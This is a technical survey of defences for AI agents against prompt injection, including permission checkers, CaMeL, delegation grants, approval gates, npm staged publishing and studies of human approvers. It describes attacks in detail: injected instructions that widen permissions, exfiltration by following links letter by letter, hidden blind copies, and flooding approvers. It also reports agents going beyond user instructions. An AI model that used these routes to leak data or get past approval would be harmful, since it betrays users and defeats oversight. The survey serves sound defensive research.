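*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a checker that compares each tool call with rules about the tool's name and the values in the call. A rule might allow Slack messages only to the user `alice`. Rules that forbid a call override rules that allow it, and Progent blocks any call that no rule covers. After a blocked call, the agent receives an error message and can try something else.

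A language model drafts the first rules from the user's request and the list of tools. In one example, the user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice, so the first rules allow only a search for that email. The to-do list includes posting a summary of recent emails on Slack. The agent needs permissions that the user never mentioned, and the drafting model has to read the email to determine which ones. If one of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, the model might add permission for that too.

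Progent therefore compares the old and new rules with a solver, a program that can prove logical statements. If A(P) is the set of calls that the rules P allow, the new rules P′ take effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Any other change needs approval, either from a person or through a setting the owner chose beforehand. In the example, permission to post on Slack needs approval, and forwarding the inbox would too, but limiting the posts to `alice` does not. Between approvals, an attacker can't widen the rules, even by completely fooling the model that drafts them.

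An attacker may still benefit when the rules are narrowed. Suppose the approved rules allow Slack messages to anyone, and the agent looks up the user's account name in a document that an attacker has edited. The drafting model then limits messages to the attacker's account, and the solver accepts the change because it is a restriction. The harm stays within the approved rules, which already allowed messages to the attacker.

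### Progent's results on AgentDojo

Researchers usually test these systems on AgentDojo, a set of simulated email, banking, Slack and travel accounts with 97 ordinary tasks. Each test combines a task with an attacker's goal. *PromptArmor* (2025) counts 629 combinations, and more recent evaluations use 949. The benchmark compares the final state of the accounts with the expected one to determine whether the task and the attack succeeded. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) shows that some tests are flawed because the injection overwrites information the agent needs, such as the bill it is supposed to pay, so the agent could not complete the task under any defence.

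Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o as both the agent and the drafting model. The table shows how often attacks succeeded under different settings.

| Setting | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No Progent | 39.9% |
| First rules only, with no updates | 2.5% |
| Updates, with every widening approved automatically | 1.0% |
| Updates, with every widening refused | Slightly below 1.0% |
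| A person reviews the first rules and every widening | 0% |

The agent completed about as many tasks with Progent as without it. The main result, 1.0%, comes from the setting that approves every update, which Shi and colleagues chose to imitate a careless user. That is a good result for such a user, but Progent's guarantee doesn't apply there, because an update that widened the rules to let the attacker in would have taken effect. The low rate depended on the injections failing to mislead the drafting model. The 0% in the last row assumes a careful reviewer who would never allow money transfers to arbitrary recipients. Only 6% of updates widened the rules, so the reviewer would have had few to check.

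On ASB, a second benchmark, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools that looked very similar to the ones the task required. Rules written by hand reduced the rate to zero.

Shi and colleagues also tried attacks on the update step, including an instruction to allow all tools, but these raised the attack success rate only slightly. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) still warns that hostile tool results may loosen the rules during an update. It also notes that Progent checks only tool calls, so it cannot stop an attack that makes the agent give the user a false answer.

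Progent's effect on ordinary work is less certain, because it reduced task completion in the AgentCap tests. The results may differ because Shi and colleagues allowed harmless read-only tools in every task and approved every widening of permissions. Progent also needs an extra model call to draft the rules, one after each tool call to decide whether they need an update, and another to write any update.

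### CaMeL: a plan fixed in advance

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2025, doesn't let the agent change its plan after reading untrusted text. It develops an earlier proposal by Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term prompt injection, to use two models, only one of which can use tools. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), Willison wrote that he had seen "alarmingly little progress" against prompt injection in two and a half years, and called the paper an exception.

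The planning model sees the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, and writes a short program. If the user wants a summary of some notes sent to Julie, a simplified version might be:

```
notes = read_file("meeting-notes")
summary = second_model("Summarise this", notes)
send_message("Julie", summary)
```

An interpreter runs the program. The planning model never sees the notes, and a second model, which has no tools, reads them. If the notes contain an instruction to email them to a stranger, that instruction may mislead the second model, but the program has no line that sends email.

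The attacker can still put false statements in the summary. If the program has an "if" statement that depends on the notes, the attacker may be able to choose which branch runs. If the program takes the recipient's name from the notes, the attacker can choose the recipient. The interpreter therefore records where each value came from, and the owner can add policies for the interpreter to check before each tool call. For example, a policy might allow private data to go only to people entitled to read it.

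Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (*Can CaMeLs Talk?*, 2026) tested CaMeL without any such policies, so their results measure only the effect of the fixed plan. They divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents, with one directing the others, and ran 949 attacks on each model.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
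| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL had no room to improve GPT-5.5's result on the benchmark, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this may only mean the benchmark's attacks are too weak for that model.

On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark about managing industrial equipment, CaMeL reduced the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Most failures occurred because the planning model had to commit to a plan before seeing the data, whereas an ordinary agent can call another tool when it finds something unexpected. The planning model also needs to know the format of every tool's answer in advance, so the researchers had to add the formats to the tool descriptions.

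A smaller test from November 2026 found a larger drop in task completion. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports that, on a set of newly generated cases, 17.5% of attacks succeeded without a defence and 2.5% succeeded with CaMeL, but the agent completed only 27.5% of its tasks with CaMeL. With PromptArmor, which tries to filter injections out of the text, 7.5% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 90% of its tasks. All these percentages are multiples of 2.5, which suggests about 40 cases, so CaMeL may have stopped only two more attacks than PromptArmor.

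Nasr and colleagues found that filters do worse once attackers adapt to them. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that CaMeL and a similar system, ROPE, resisted adaptive attacks best, because they restrict where the values in a tool call may come from instead of looking for malicious text.

Other critics have found faults in CaMeL's interpreter. According to Peters-Gill and colleagues, Garby, Gordon and Sands showed that the interpreter can label a value as trusted even though the value depends on an untrusted condition. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that Python is a poor choice for the plans, because features such as exceptions make it hard to prove where data can go. These are faults in one implementation, and a stricter interpreter could correct them.

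CaMeL and Progent also depend on different assumptions. If Progent rejects every change that would widen the agent's permissions, its rules hold even when an attacker controls the agent completely. CaMeL protects the planning model by keeping attackers' text away from it. If that model has a backdoor, the plan may be malicious, and only the policies on tool calls remain as a defense.

### When one agent instructs another

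In the tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, every attack that got past CaMeL succeeded at the point where one agent instructed another. In a demonstration, the user asks for a summary of job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack. A database agent fetches the records, one of which contains an injected instruction. The directing agent has the records summarised, then puts the summary in a message telling a notification agent to send it. The notification agent's planning model treats the whole message, including the injected instruction, as its user's request, so it adds a step that emails the applicants' details to an outsider.

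Each agent ran CaMeL correctly, but the last one wrote its plan after reading the attacker's text. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that, under a mild assumption, this can happen in any such system with at least two agents and one tool that returns untrusted data. They fix this by sending the instruction and the data separately. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the receiving planner never sees the data. With this change, no attack succeeded on any of the five models, but task completion on AssetOpsBench fell by another 3.2 points on average.

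DelegateGuard limits what the second agent can do, but doesn't try to keep it from being hijacked. It attaches a grant to the work and lets each agent pass on only the same permissions or fewer. If the user cancels the task, every grant derived from it stops working.

To test these limits, Tran-Truong and colleagues wrote 26 attacks, most of which used only permissions the agent already had. Eighteen leaked data when nothing restricted the agents, but only three did with DelegateGuard. A list of approved destinations also let through only three, but it failed in ten further cases that DelegateGuard stopped. In five of these, an agent tried to send data after the user had cancelled the task, and in the other five it sent the wrong data to an approved destination. A filter that looked for the secret text prevented every leak, but it also blocked four of five legitimate tasks.

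All three of DelegateGuard's leaks came from a code-review task that required the agent to post a comment outsiders could read, so the monitor would also have needed to check the comment's content to prevent them.

### Permissions that outlast the step that needed them

Permissions that cover a whole task may be broader than most of the task requires. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that adds a timeout setting to one file and briefly needs to edit a second. Agents commonly keep such access until the task ends, so an attacker who hijacks the agent later in the task can still change the second file.

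Santos-Grueiro's monitor, PORTICO, works from a contract that somebody writes before the task. The contract lists the files the agent can use from the start, those it may request later, and the events that end each temporary permission, such as the tests passing. When the agent requests a listed file, PORTICO issues a handle that the agent must use for every read or write, and cancels it once the event ending that permission occurs. The agent can't create new permissions or keep old ones just by saying it needs them.

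For comparison, Santos-Grueiro built a version of PORTICO that issued the same permissions at the same moments but never cancelled them. The two versions performed identically until the cancellation. In ten runs, the agent then tried to read the temporary file again. PORTICO refused all ten attempts, and the other version allowed them all. In six more cases, a live model received a malicious instruction to reuse an old handle for writing a file, changing a repository's git data or contacting an outside server. The model succeeded in all six cases without cancellation and in none with PORTICO. These tests show that cancellation works, but they don't measure how often a real attacker would find an old permission useful.

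PORTICO also made it harder for agents to finish their work. In 37 coding exercises, each run five times, they completed 161 of 185 runs, compared with 180 under a fixed list of permissions. When PORTICO issued no temporary permissions, they completed 21%. In tests on real Python projects, agents finished 31 of 42 runs with PORTICO and all 42 when permissions lasted for the whole task. Some permissions ended too early, and the agent couldn't renew them or didn't try.

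Cancellation helps most when the hijack comes late. In the worst case, an attacker controls the agent from the start and can request every file the contract lists. An attacker can also keep a permission active by making sure the tests never pass, so the contract needs another way to end the permission, such as a time limit or the end of a phase of the work.

### Permissions that are dangerous together

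An owner who approves permissions one at a time can miss a dangerous combination. An agent that can read private files but can't send anything has no way to leak them. One that can send messages but has no private data has nothing to leak. If D(P) is the most harm an attacker can do with a set of permissions P, then

D({read, send}) can be much larger than D({read}) + D({send})

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three properties that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. The agent in the GitLost demonstration had all three. Willison warns that MCP, the protocol many agents use to reach their tools, encourages users to combine tools from different makers. No maker controls the combination, even if each can secure its own tool. The ability to communicate externally is easy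 to overlook. For example, an agent that can load an image from a web address can send out stolen text by putting it in the address.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns a similar list into a rule for designers. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- [A] It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It changes state or communicates externally.

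An agent that needs all three should work only under supervision, such as a person's approval. Meta applies the rule to an email assistant. The assistant could read only messages from trusted senders, which removes A. It could work in a test environment with no real data, which removes B. Or it could send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft, which removes most of C.

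Willison argues in *New prompt injection papers* (2025) that one of the permitted pairs, A and C, still lets an agent do harm without private data, because an attacker can make it change things. Deleting a public website, for example, requires no secrets. Meta could reply that a system worth protecting counts as sensitive under B, but designers would then have to decide what is sensitive before they could apply the rule. Meta says that the rule supplements least privilege and doesn't replace it.

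### Can a useful agent do without one of the three?

An email assistant is of little use unless it can read strangers' messages, see the inbox and send replies. Meta concedes that some of the uses people most want don't fit the rule, especially agents meant to work in the background without waiting for a person.

One way around this is to give the agent its permissions at different times. Meta suggests an agent could first search the web without access to private data, and then switch permanently to internal systems with communication turned off. The untrusted text may still be in the agent's memory after the switch, but an injected instruction can no longer make the agent send anything out. The agent could still damage the internal systems if it has permission to change them.

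Another option is to restrict only external communication, which Willison considers the easiest property to remove. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, released in June 2026, limits the outgoing requests that ChatGPT can make. Willison approves of it because the limits don't depend on a model's judgement, but notes that its existence implies that the default settings give weaker protection. OpenAI's security chief said the mode wasn't meant for everyone, since it makes the product less useful.

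Such restrictions must leave no gaps. To stop an attacker from getting Claude to put private data into a new address, Anthropic let Claude's web tool open only addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that appeared on a page it had already fetched. Ayush Paul built a website with a link for each letter of the alphabet and told Claude to spell out the user's name by following the links. The rule allowed every address, and the order of the visits revealed the name. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links on pages it has fetched.

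Anthropic has also argued that better models and checks can make it acceptable for an agent to have all three properties. In tests it commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in Claude Code's auto mode, in which an automated check replaces most requests for approval. Willison wants more independent confirmation. A software project's instructions might tell the agent to install a package before running the project's tests, and if that package is malicious, the agent will have done nothing unusual by installing it.

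CaMeL's policies allow an agent to both read private files and send messages, but block any message containing data from a private file that the recipient isn't entitled to see. This protection depends on the interpreter tracking the data correctly.

### The release agent with a grant for one task

The release agent reads bug reports from strangers, has access to the npm registry and publishes packages. If the registry counts as a sensitive system, the agent has all three of Meta's properties, and the Rule of Two would require supervision. A grant limits the damage if that supervision fails.

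Suppose a checker holds the account-wide token, and the maintainer asks the agent to release version 2.4.1 of chart-tools. The checker derives a grant for that one release before the agent reads anything, so B is 1 and the bound is

D ≤ h × min(1, 30 × 150, 1) = h

The table shows how the number changes with the request and the way the grant is written, assuming the agent can publish only through the checker.

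| Request and grant | Packages an attacker can poison |
|---|---|
| "Release chart-tools 2.4.1", with a grant for that release | 1 |
| "Release whatever is ready", with a grant for the repository's packages | 40 |
| "Release whatever is ready", with a grant for one release from the repository | 1, chosen by the attacker |
| The first grant, revised after reading bug reports, with every widening approved | 300 |
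| The first grant, revised after reading bug reports, with every widening refused | 1 |

In the third row, the attacker supplies the package's name but can't exceed the grant. The attacker will choose the most popular of the 40 packages, so the harm may be much greater than in the first row, even though the count is the same. If the maintainer names the package instead, the attacker can't choose it.

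The fourth row starts with the same narrow grant as the first. The limit disappears because the model that revises the grant has read the attacker's text, and nothing outside the model blocks the change. If the maintainer never widens the grant, an agent that really needs more access has to stop and ask a person.

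## Human approval that the agent cannot give itself

An agent that needs more access than its grant allows can ask a person, and an approval gate blocks the action until that person consents. A gate is harder to build for a hijacked agent than for one that only makes mistakes, because the attacker may control both the wording of the question and the channel that carries the answer. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) cites a red-team exercise in which an agent asked twice for confirmation before a destructive reset. Both times, the person who had requested the reset confirmed it, and that person was not the agent's owner.

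### When a gate holds

A login code sent to a phone protects an account because somebody who has stolen the password doesn't have the phone. Kodathala and colleagues apply the same test to agents. An approval protects an action only if an attacker who controls the agent can't produce the approval, and only if it covers exactly the action that follows. In practice, a gate has to meet four conditions:

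1. The service that carries out the action enforces the gate, so the agent can't go around it.
2. The agent can't reach whatever the person approves with, such as a security key.
3. The approver sees the action itself, not the agent's description of it.
4. The approval works once, for that action alone.

Many familiar kinds of approval fail at least one of these.

| Kind of approval | What an attacker who controls the agent can do |
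|---|---|
| Typing "yes" in the agent's chat | Write the question, and perhaps the answer too |
| A button on a phone, next to text the agent wrote | Leave something out of the text |
| A one-time code | Use the code for a different action |
| Approval of a whole session | Take any further action in that session |

This protection also depends on the service's settings. Verdaccio, software for running a private package registry, can hold new releases in a queue until somebody approves them. Verdaccio's *Two-factor authentication* describes two modes. By default, approving a release requires a code from the user's second factor. The other mode doesn't require one, so an attacker with a suitable token could presumably submit a release and then approve it.

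Kodathala and colleagues built a gateway that meets all four conditions if the agent has no other route to the service. It runs on a separate computer and converts each of the agent's requests into a standard description that includes every value. It generates the approval card from this description and shows the agent's explanation only in a box marked as untrusted. The person approves on a phone, which signs a hash of the description. The gateway then carries out the request from its stored description, so the agent can't change the request after the approval.

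In one example from Kodathala and colleagues, a user asks an agent to email a report to their boss, and the hijacked agent adds a blind copy to the attacker's address without mentioning it. The researchers showed this request to 15 language models acting as automated approvers. All 15 approved it when they saw the agent's description, and all refused it when they saw the gateway's card. Over a larger set of attacks, the card raised the share that the models caught from 30% to 98%. The models also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material.

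These tests involved no people, so they did not measure how often a person would read the card. Approving on a separate phone did no better than approving a trusted card on the agent's own computer, which suggests that the card matters more than the phone. However, approval on the agent's computer fails if the attacker controls that computer.

Existing products often don't meet the fourth condition. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten software frameworks that run agents. In four of the eight where they could check this condition, the action could still change between approval and execution.

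### How npm's staged publishing works

GitHub introduced a gate for npm releases in May 2026, called staged publishing. A release goes through five steps:

1. The build job produces the package file and submits it with the command `npm stage publish` instead of `npm publish`. This doesn't require a second factor.
2. npm puts the file in a queue, where the public can't install it.
3. npm scans the file for malware. The approval button stays disabled until the scan has finished.
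4. A maintainer checks the release. The queue lists its name, version, publisher and a hash of the file, and the maintainer can download the file to inspect it.
5. The maintainer approves or rejects the release and confirms the choice with a second factor. An approved release goes public.

The registry itself enforces the approval step. According to npm, the short-lived tokens that build jobs receive through trusted publishing can submit a release but can't approve one. The maintainer can examine the actual file, which the job can't replace after submitting it. If TanStack's release job had only been able to stage releases, its 84 malicious versions would have been queued for approval instead of published.

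A reviewed environment on GitHub also makes a release wait for a person's approval, but the reviewers approve the job before it has built anything, so they can't inspect the result. They approve with their GitHub accounts, whereas staged publishing requires the second factor of an npm account, which helps if the attacker has taken over a maintainer's GitHub account, as in the GHAPPIER attack.

The maintainer can still weaken the gate by approving on the computer where the agent runs. Malware there could display one release and submit the approval for another. A security key doesn't prevent this because it signs a request without displaying it, as Kodathala and colleagues point out. A typed code is worse. In Yarn, an alternative program for managing npm packages, the command for approving a release takes the release's identifier and accepts a one-time code that is not specific to that release.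 An attacker who intercepts the code before it expires could try it on another release. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* therefore recommends approving from a trusted device.

### Closing the routes around the queue

A queue gives no protection if the attacker can still publish directly. npm warns that staged publishing alone does not make an account more secure. The table shows what each kind of credential can do.

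| Credential | Submit to the queue | Publish directly | Approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token that skips the second factor | Yes | Yes, unless the package's settings forbid it | Only with a second factor |
| Other granular token, or a login session | Yes | Only with a second factor | Only with a second factor |
| Short-lived token from trusted publishing | If the maintainer allows it | If the maintainer allows it | No |

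The maintainer therefore has to close two routes. The first is direct publishing by a trusted publisher, which has been off by default for new publishers since September 2026. GitHub recommends leaving it off for every trusted publisher, because a release needs to match only one of them.

The second route is a token that skips the second factor, like the one in the release-agent example. npm advises maintainers to delete these tokens and to set each package to refuse publishing by token. GitHub plans to end direct publishing with these tokens in January 2027, after which they will only work for reading private packages and submitting releases to the queue.

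### Support and criticism

Other tools quickly added support for staged publishing. InfoQ's *npm Staged Publishing Available* lists Yarn, the similar program pnpm, and release-it, which automates releases. Their support makes staged publishing easier to adopt but doesn't show how many maintainers use it.

Adnan Khan, who discovered the flaw in Cline's bug-sorting agent, urged everyone who publishes on npm to turn the feature on immediately. A critic on Hacker News called it a band aid that would hurt security in the long run. Another commenter replied that the feature, combined with trusted publishing, stops a whole class of attacks through hijacked build jobs. That is true for a malicious release that no maintainer expects, provided that the maintainer checks the release before approving it. A third commenter doubted that maintainers would use the feature at all, and some asked whether npm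 should require it.

### One approval for up to 100 packages

Many projects release dozens of packages together from one repository. At first, their maintainers had to approve each package separately with a second factor, and some complained that this made staged publishing impractical. npm is introducing batch approval, which lets a maintainer approve up to 100 releases with a single confirmation. A batch can contain only one version of each package.

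npm asks the maintainer to review every name and version in the confirmation window. The approval still applies to a definite list of files, so a hijacked job can't add another release afterwards. But the maintainer makes one decision instead of 100, and a mistake is hard to undo. npm processes the releases independently and doesn't withdraw those that have already succeeded if another fails.

Some npm approvals cover a period of time instead of a list. GitHub's *General availability of improved 2FA experience in npm* (2022) describes an option that lets a maintainer publish repeatedly for five minutes after one second-factor check, as long as the requests come from the same internet address and use the same access token. If a maintainer chose this option on a computer shared with a hijacked release agent, it could expose 150 packages, at 30 per minute. npm says a similar option for setting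 up trusted publishers lets a maintainer change the settings of about 80 packages in five minutes.

### Payment approvals under European law

European payment law has stricter rules about what an approval covers. Under the second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), customers have to confirm most remote payments with at least two factors, which together produce an authentication code. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) requires what it calls dynamic linking:

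- The payer sees the amount and the payee.
- The code is specific to that amount and payee.
- Any change to either one invalidates the code.

The bank must not accept a code more than once. It must also protect the displayed information from tampering and ensure that breaching one factor doesn't compromise the other. If the customer requests and approves the payment on the same phone, the bank must reduce the risk that malware on the phone controls both steps.

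These rules cover the last three conditions for a sound gate. They also let a single code approve a batch of payments if the code is specific to the total amount and the payees. The regulation doesn't explicitly require the code to cover how the total is divided, so a system that met only the minimum requirements might let an attacker move money from one listed payee to another. npm's batches don't have this weakness, because each entry refers to a particular file.

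A software release is also harder to approve than an ordinary payment, which a customer can judge from the amount and the payee. A maintainer can't tell from a package's name and version what code it contains. The hash identifies the file exactly, but it is useful only to someone who can compare it with the hash of a file they trust.

### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, attackers stole more than $1.4 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, even though at least three people had to sign each transfer. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) reconstructs how the attackers obtained the signatures.

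Bybit kept the money in a wallet that its staff managed through a website made by another company, Safe. The attackers compromised a Safe developer's computer and altered the website's code. The altered site worked normally for everyone except Bybit's signers. When they opened a routine transfer between two of Bybit's wallets, the site probably showed them the transfer they expected, but sent a different transaction to their signing devices. Signing it gave the attackers control of the wallet.

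The gate met most of the conditions. The blockchain, not the website, checked the signatures, and the attackers did not need to steal a signing key. Each signature was valid only for the exact transaction the signer's device received. The gate failed because the signers relied on a display that the attackers controlled. Requiring three signatures didn't help much, since all the signers used the same website.

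The signing devices gave the signers a second chance to notice the change. An analyst quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* says they approved the transaction without checking the full details on the devices. But Rivas and colleagues show that a careful signer might have missed the change too. Some devices can't display such transactions in readable form, and on those that can, the main difference from an ordinary transfer was one technical setting, which Bybit had legitimately used in January. Rivas and colleagues suggest a simpler wallet whose transactions people can read, and a separate program that compares each transaction with Bybit's own rules.

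### How often people notice a bad request

Even a perfect display doesn't help if the approver has stopped reading it. Researchers observed this with security warnings long before AI agents. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) summarises some of the findings. Few phone users read or understood the permissions an app requested during installation, and people tended to accept consent windows that looked like familiar boilerplate. A warning's design strongly affected how well it worked.

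Agents that ask for approval before most commands seem to produce the same habit. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These rates alone don't prove carelessness, since most of the requests were probably safe.

Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task and replaced one approval request in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused when it came early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more earlier requests. One weakness of the study is that Anthropic published it to explain why it was replacing most approval requests with an automated check. Another is that the testers worked in an artificial environment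 where a mistake could not damage anything of their own, so they may have been less careful than usual.

Two academic experiments found higher rates. Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 volunteers, each of whom judged 12 requests from an agent, six of them harmful. In one scenario, the user had told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent asked to send the auditor a report containing the raw invoice data. Nothing in the request itself looked wrong. The volunteers approved 55% of the harmful requests when they saw an ordinary prompt.

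In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated assistant for a day of errands. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these seven. Most of the seven were less clearly harmful than Anthropic's dangerous commands, and some people may have approved them because they liked the idea. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight.

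The table puts the three experiments side by side.

| Experiment | People | Share of requests that were bad | Bad requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, coding commands | 1,053 | One per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 20 | 50% | 45.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues, prompt that states the consequence | 20 | 50% | 75.8% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 34 | 39% | 59.6% |
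| Yan, approval after a model has filtered out some safe actions | 44 | 70% | 53.9% |

The experiments differ too much for a strict comparison, but people did far worse in the only one where bad requests were rare, as they normally are in real work. Anthropic's 13.6% may therefore be closer than the other figures to what an agent's owner should expect from a person who approves commands all day.

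People may also fail to notice that an agent is working against them when no prompt alerts them. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people realistic tasks to do with a compromised agent. One task was to choose a job candidate from a set of résumés, one of which contained hidden instructions. Only 8.6% of the participants noticed anything wrong. In some scenarios, experts in the field did worse than other people, apparently because they focused on how the agent worked rather than what it produced.

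Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code's users had at some point switched off approval prompts or told the program not to ask again about shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the reported cases. In 80, the user had approved everything automatically, and in 31, the prompt didn't show what the command would do (some cases involved both). For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine but doesn't show what is in the script.

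### Would rare prompts work better?

Defenders of human approval can argue that these results are evidence against frequent prompts, not against approval itself, because a maintainer who approves one release a week is in a different position from a programmer who approves 100 commands a day. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests stronger warnings or an extra confirmation for actions that are hard to reverse.

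Some of Anthropic's data support this. The testers performed worse as the number of prompts grew. Users also reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents before starting work, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They evidently read the plans, although they may reject many for reasons unrelated to safety.

However, fewer prompts don't seem to be enough. Even early in a session, about 83% of Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command. In Yan's experiment, a model cut the prompts from 18 to 10 by approving safe actions itself, and people blocked slightly less of the assistant's overreach than when they judged every action. A third group set their own rules beforehand and received about 11 prompts each. They blocked only about 40% of the overreach, mostly because they approved two-thirds of what their rules referred back to them. Yan's sessions lasted about 11 minutes,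 though, which is too short to test how people respond to one prompt a week. At Bybit, the signers approved the wrong transaction even though the stakes were very high.

Better information made a larger difference. Hossain and colleagues compared four versions of the prompt, each with 20 people.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
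|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact values in the request | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The values, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing people more facts. The last version arranged those facts so that people could see, for instance, that the attached report came from the raw invoices. This arrangement probably helped too, but the test included so few people that the difference between it and the full log could be due to chance.

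People also took about twice as long to judge the better prompts as the short description. At 33 seconds each, 100 decisions would take 55 minutes. This is the best argument for making prompts rare, because an owner can't expect people to spend 33 seconds on every command but can reasonably ask for it before a release. None of these experiments tested a maintainer who had time to unpack a release and compare it with the source code, so nobody knows how well staged publishing works when people use it carefully.

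A gate also has to limit repeated requests. If a person refuses each harmful request with probability c, and each decision is independent, the chance that at least one of n requests gets through is

1 − cⁿ

With the best prompt in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, c is 0.758, so an attacker who makes five attempts succeeds about 75% of the time. This assumes that decisions are independent, but a person who notices one attack will probably be more suspicious of the next request. Even so, Kodathala and colleagues found that flooding a simulated approver with requests succeeded between 45% and 60% of the time, despite their gateway's limits on the number of requests. None of the seven frameworks they could test for such a limit had one within a session.

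An automated check can handle some of the approvals. In Anthropic's study, its classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six that it had missed. Requiring approval from both the classifier and the testers would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. But the classifier is also a model and makes mistakes. In an earlier test, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

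### The release agent with staged publishing

Suppose the maintainer restricts the trusted publisher of the repository's 40 packages to staging and sets the packages to refuse tokens. An attacker who hijacks the agent and gains control of the release job can submit 40 poisoned releases in 80 seconds, but none of them becomes public without approval. The gate therefore acts as a cap, with B equal to the number of malicious releases that the maintainer approves:

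D ≤ h × min(40, 30 × 60, B)

B is zero if the maintainer rejects all the queued releases, but if the maintainer approves them all in one careless batch, B is 40 and the gate has achieved nothing. The job's token expires after an hour, but the releases stay in the queue, so a maintainer who discovers a hijack has to reject them as well as shut the attacker out.

| Arrangement | Packages poisoned without approval | Packages poisoned by one careless confirmation |
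|---|---|---|
| Workflow may publish directly | 40 | No confirmation needed |
| Workflow may only stage, but the agent still has the account-wide token | 300 | No confirmation needed |
| The same token after January 2027 | 0 | 100 |
| Workflow may only stage, with no token and batch approval | 0 | 40 |
| Workflow may only stage, with no token and separate approvals | 0 | 1 |

The second row assumes that the account's packages still accept tokens. In the third row, the attacker can submit all 300 packages, but the maintainer would have to confirm three batches to release them.

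Separate approvals have another advantage, because the maintainer can stop as soon as one release looks wrong. Let p be the chance that the maintainer approves something malicious. A batch of 40 then leads to 40p poisoned packages on average. If the maintainer judges the releases one at a time and rejects all the rest after noticing the first bad one, the average is

p + p² + … + p⁴⁰

With p = 0.864, the rate in Anthropic's study, batch approval leads to an average of about 35 poisoned packages, and separate approvals lead to about 6. With p = 0.242, the best rate in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the averages are about 10 and 0.3. The two rates come from different tasks. The calculation also assumes that decisions are independent, but somebody who misses the first bad release will probably miss the second too, so the real advantage of separate approvals is smaller.

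A queue of 40 releases should make any maintainer suspicious on a day when only one is due. A patient attacker would submit only a tampered version 2.4.1 of chart-tools, the release the maintainer is expecting. The maintainer would have to examine the file or compare it with a clean build to catch the tampering.

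## Caps, delays and reversible actions

An approval gate is only as reliable as the person who approves the requests. A service can also limit every agent in advance, without judging whether a particular request is legitimate. It can cap how much an agent does, delay each action so that somebody can cancel it, or keep what it needs to undo the action.

### Caps that the service counts

A cap on the number of actions sets B in the damage bound. A cap on their total value is even simpler. An attacker who hijacks an agent with a $100 spending limit can steal at most $100.

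A limit on each payment doesn't cap the total. If the attacker can pay up to p dollars at a time, the loss can reach

p × r × min(T, R)

With a limit of $100 per payment, 30 payments a minute and 150 minutes until revocation, that comes to $450,000.

AgentCore payments, a service from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, caps an agent's total spending. Each payment belongs to a session with a spending limit and an expiry time, such as $100 within 60 minutes in an example from AWS's *Create a payment session*. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments is now generally available*, ordinary code outside the model checks each payment and refuses any that would exceed the limit. The agent never sees the wallet's credentials.

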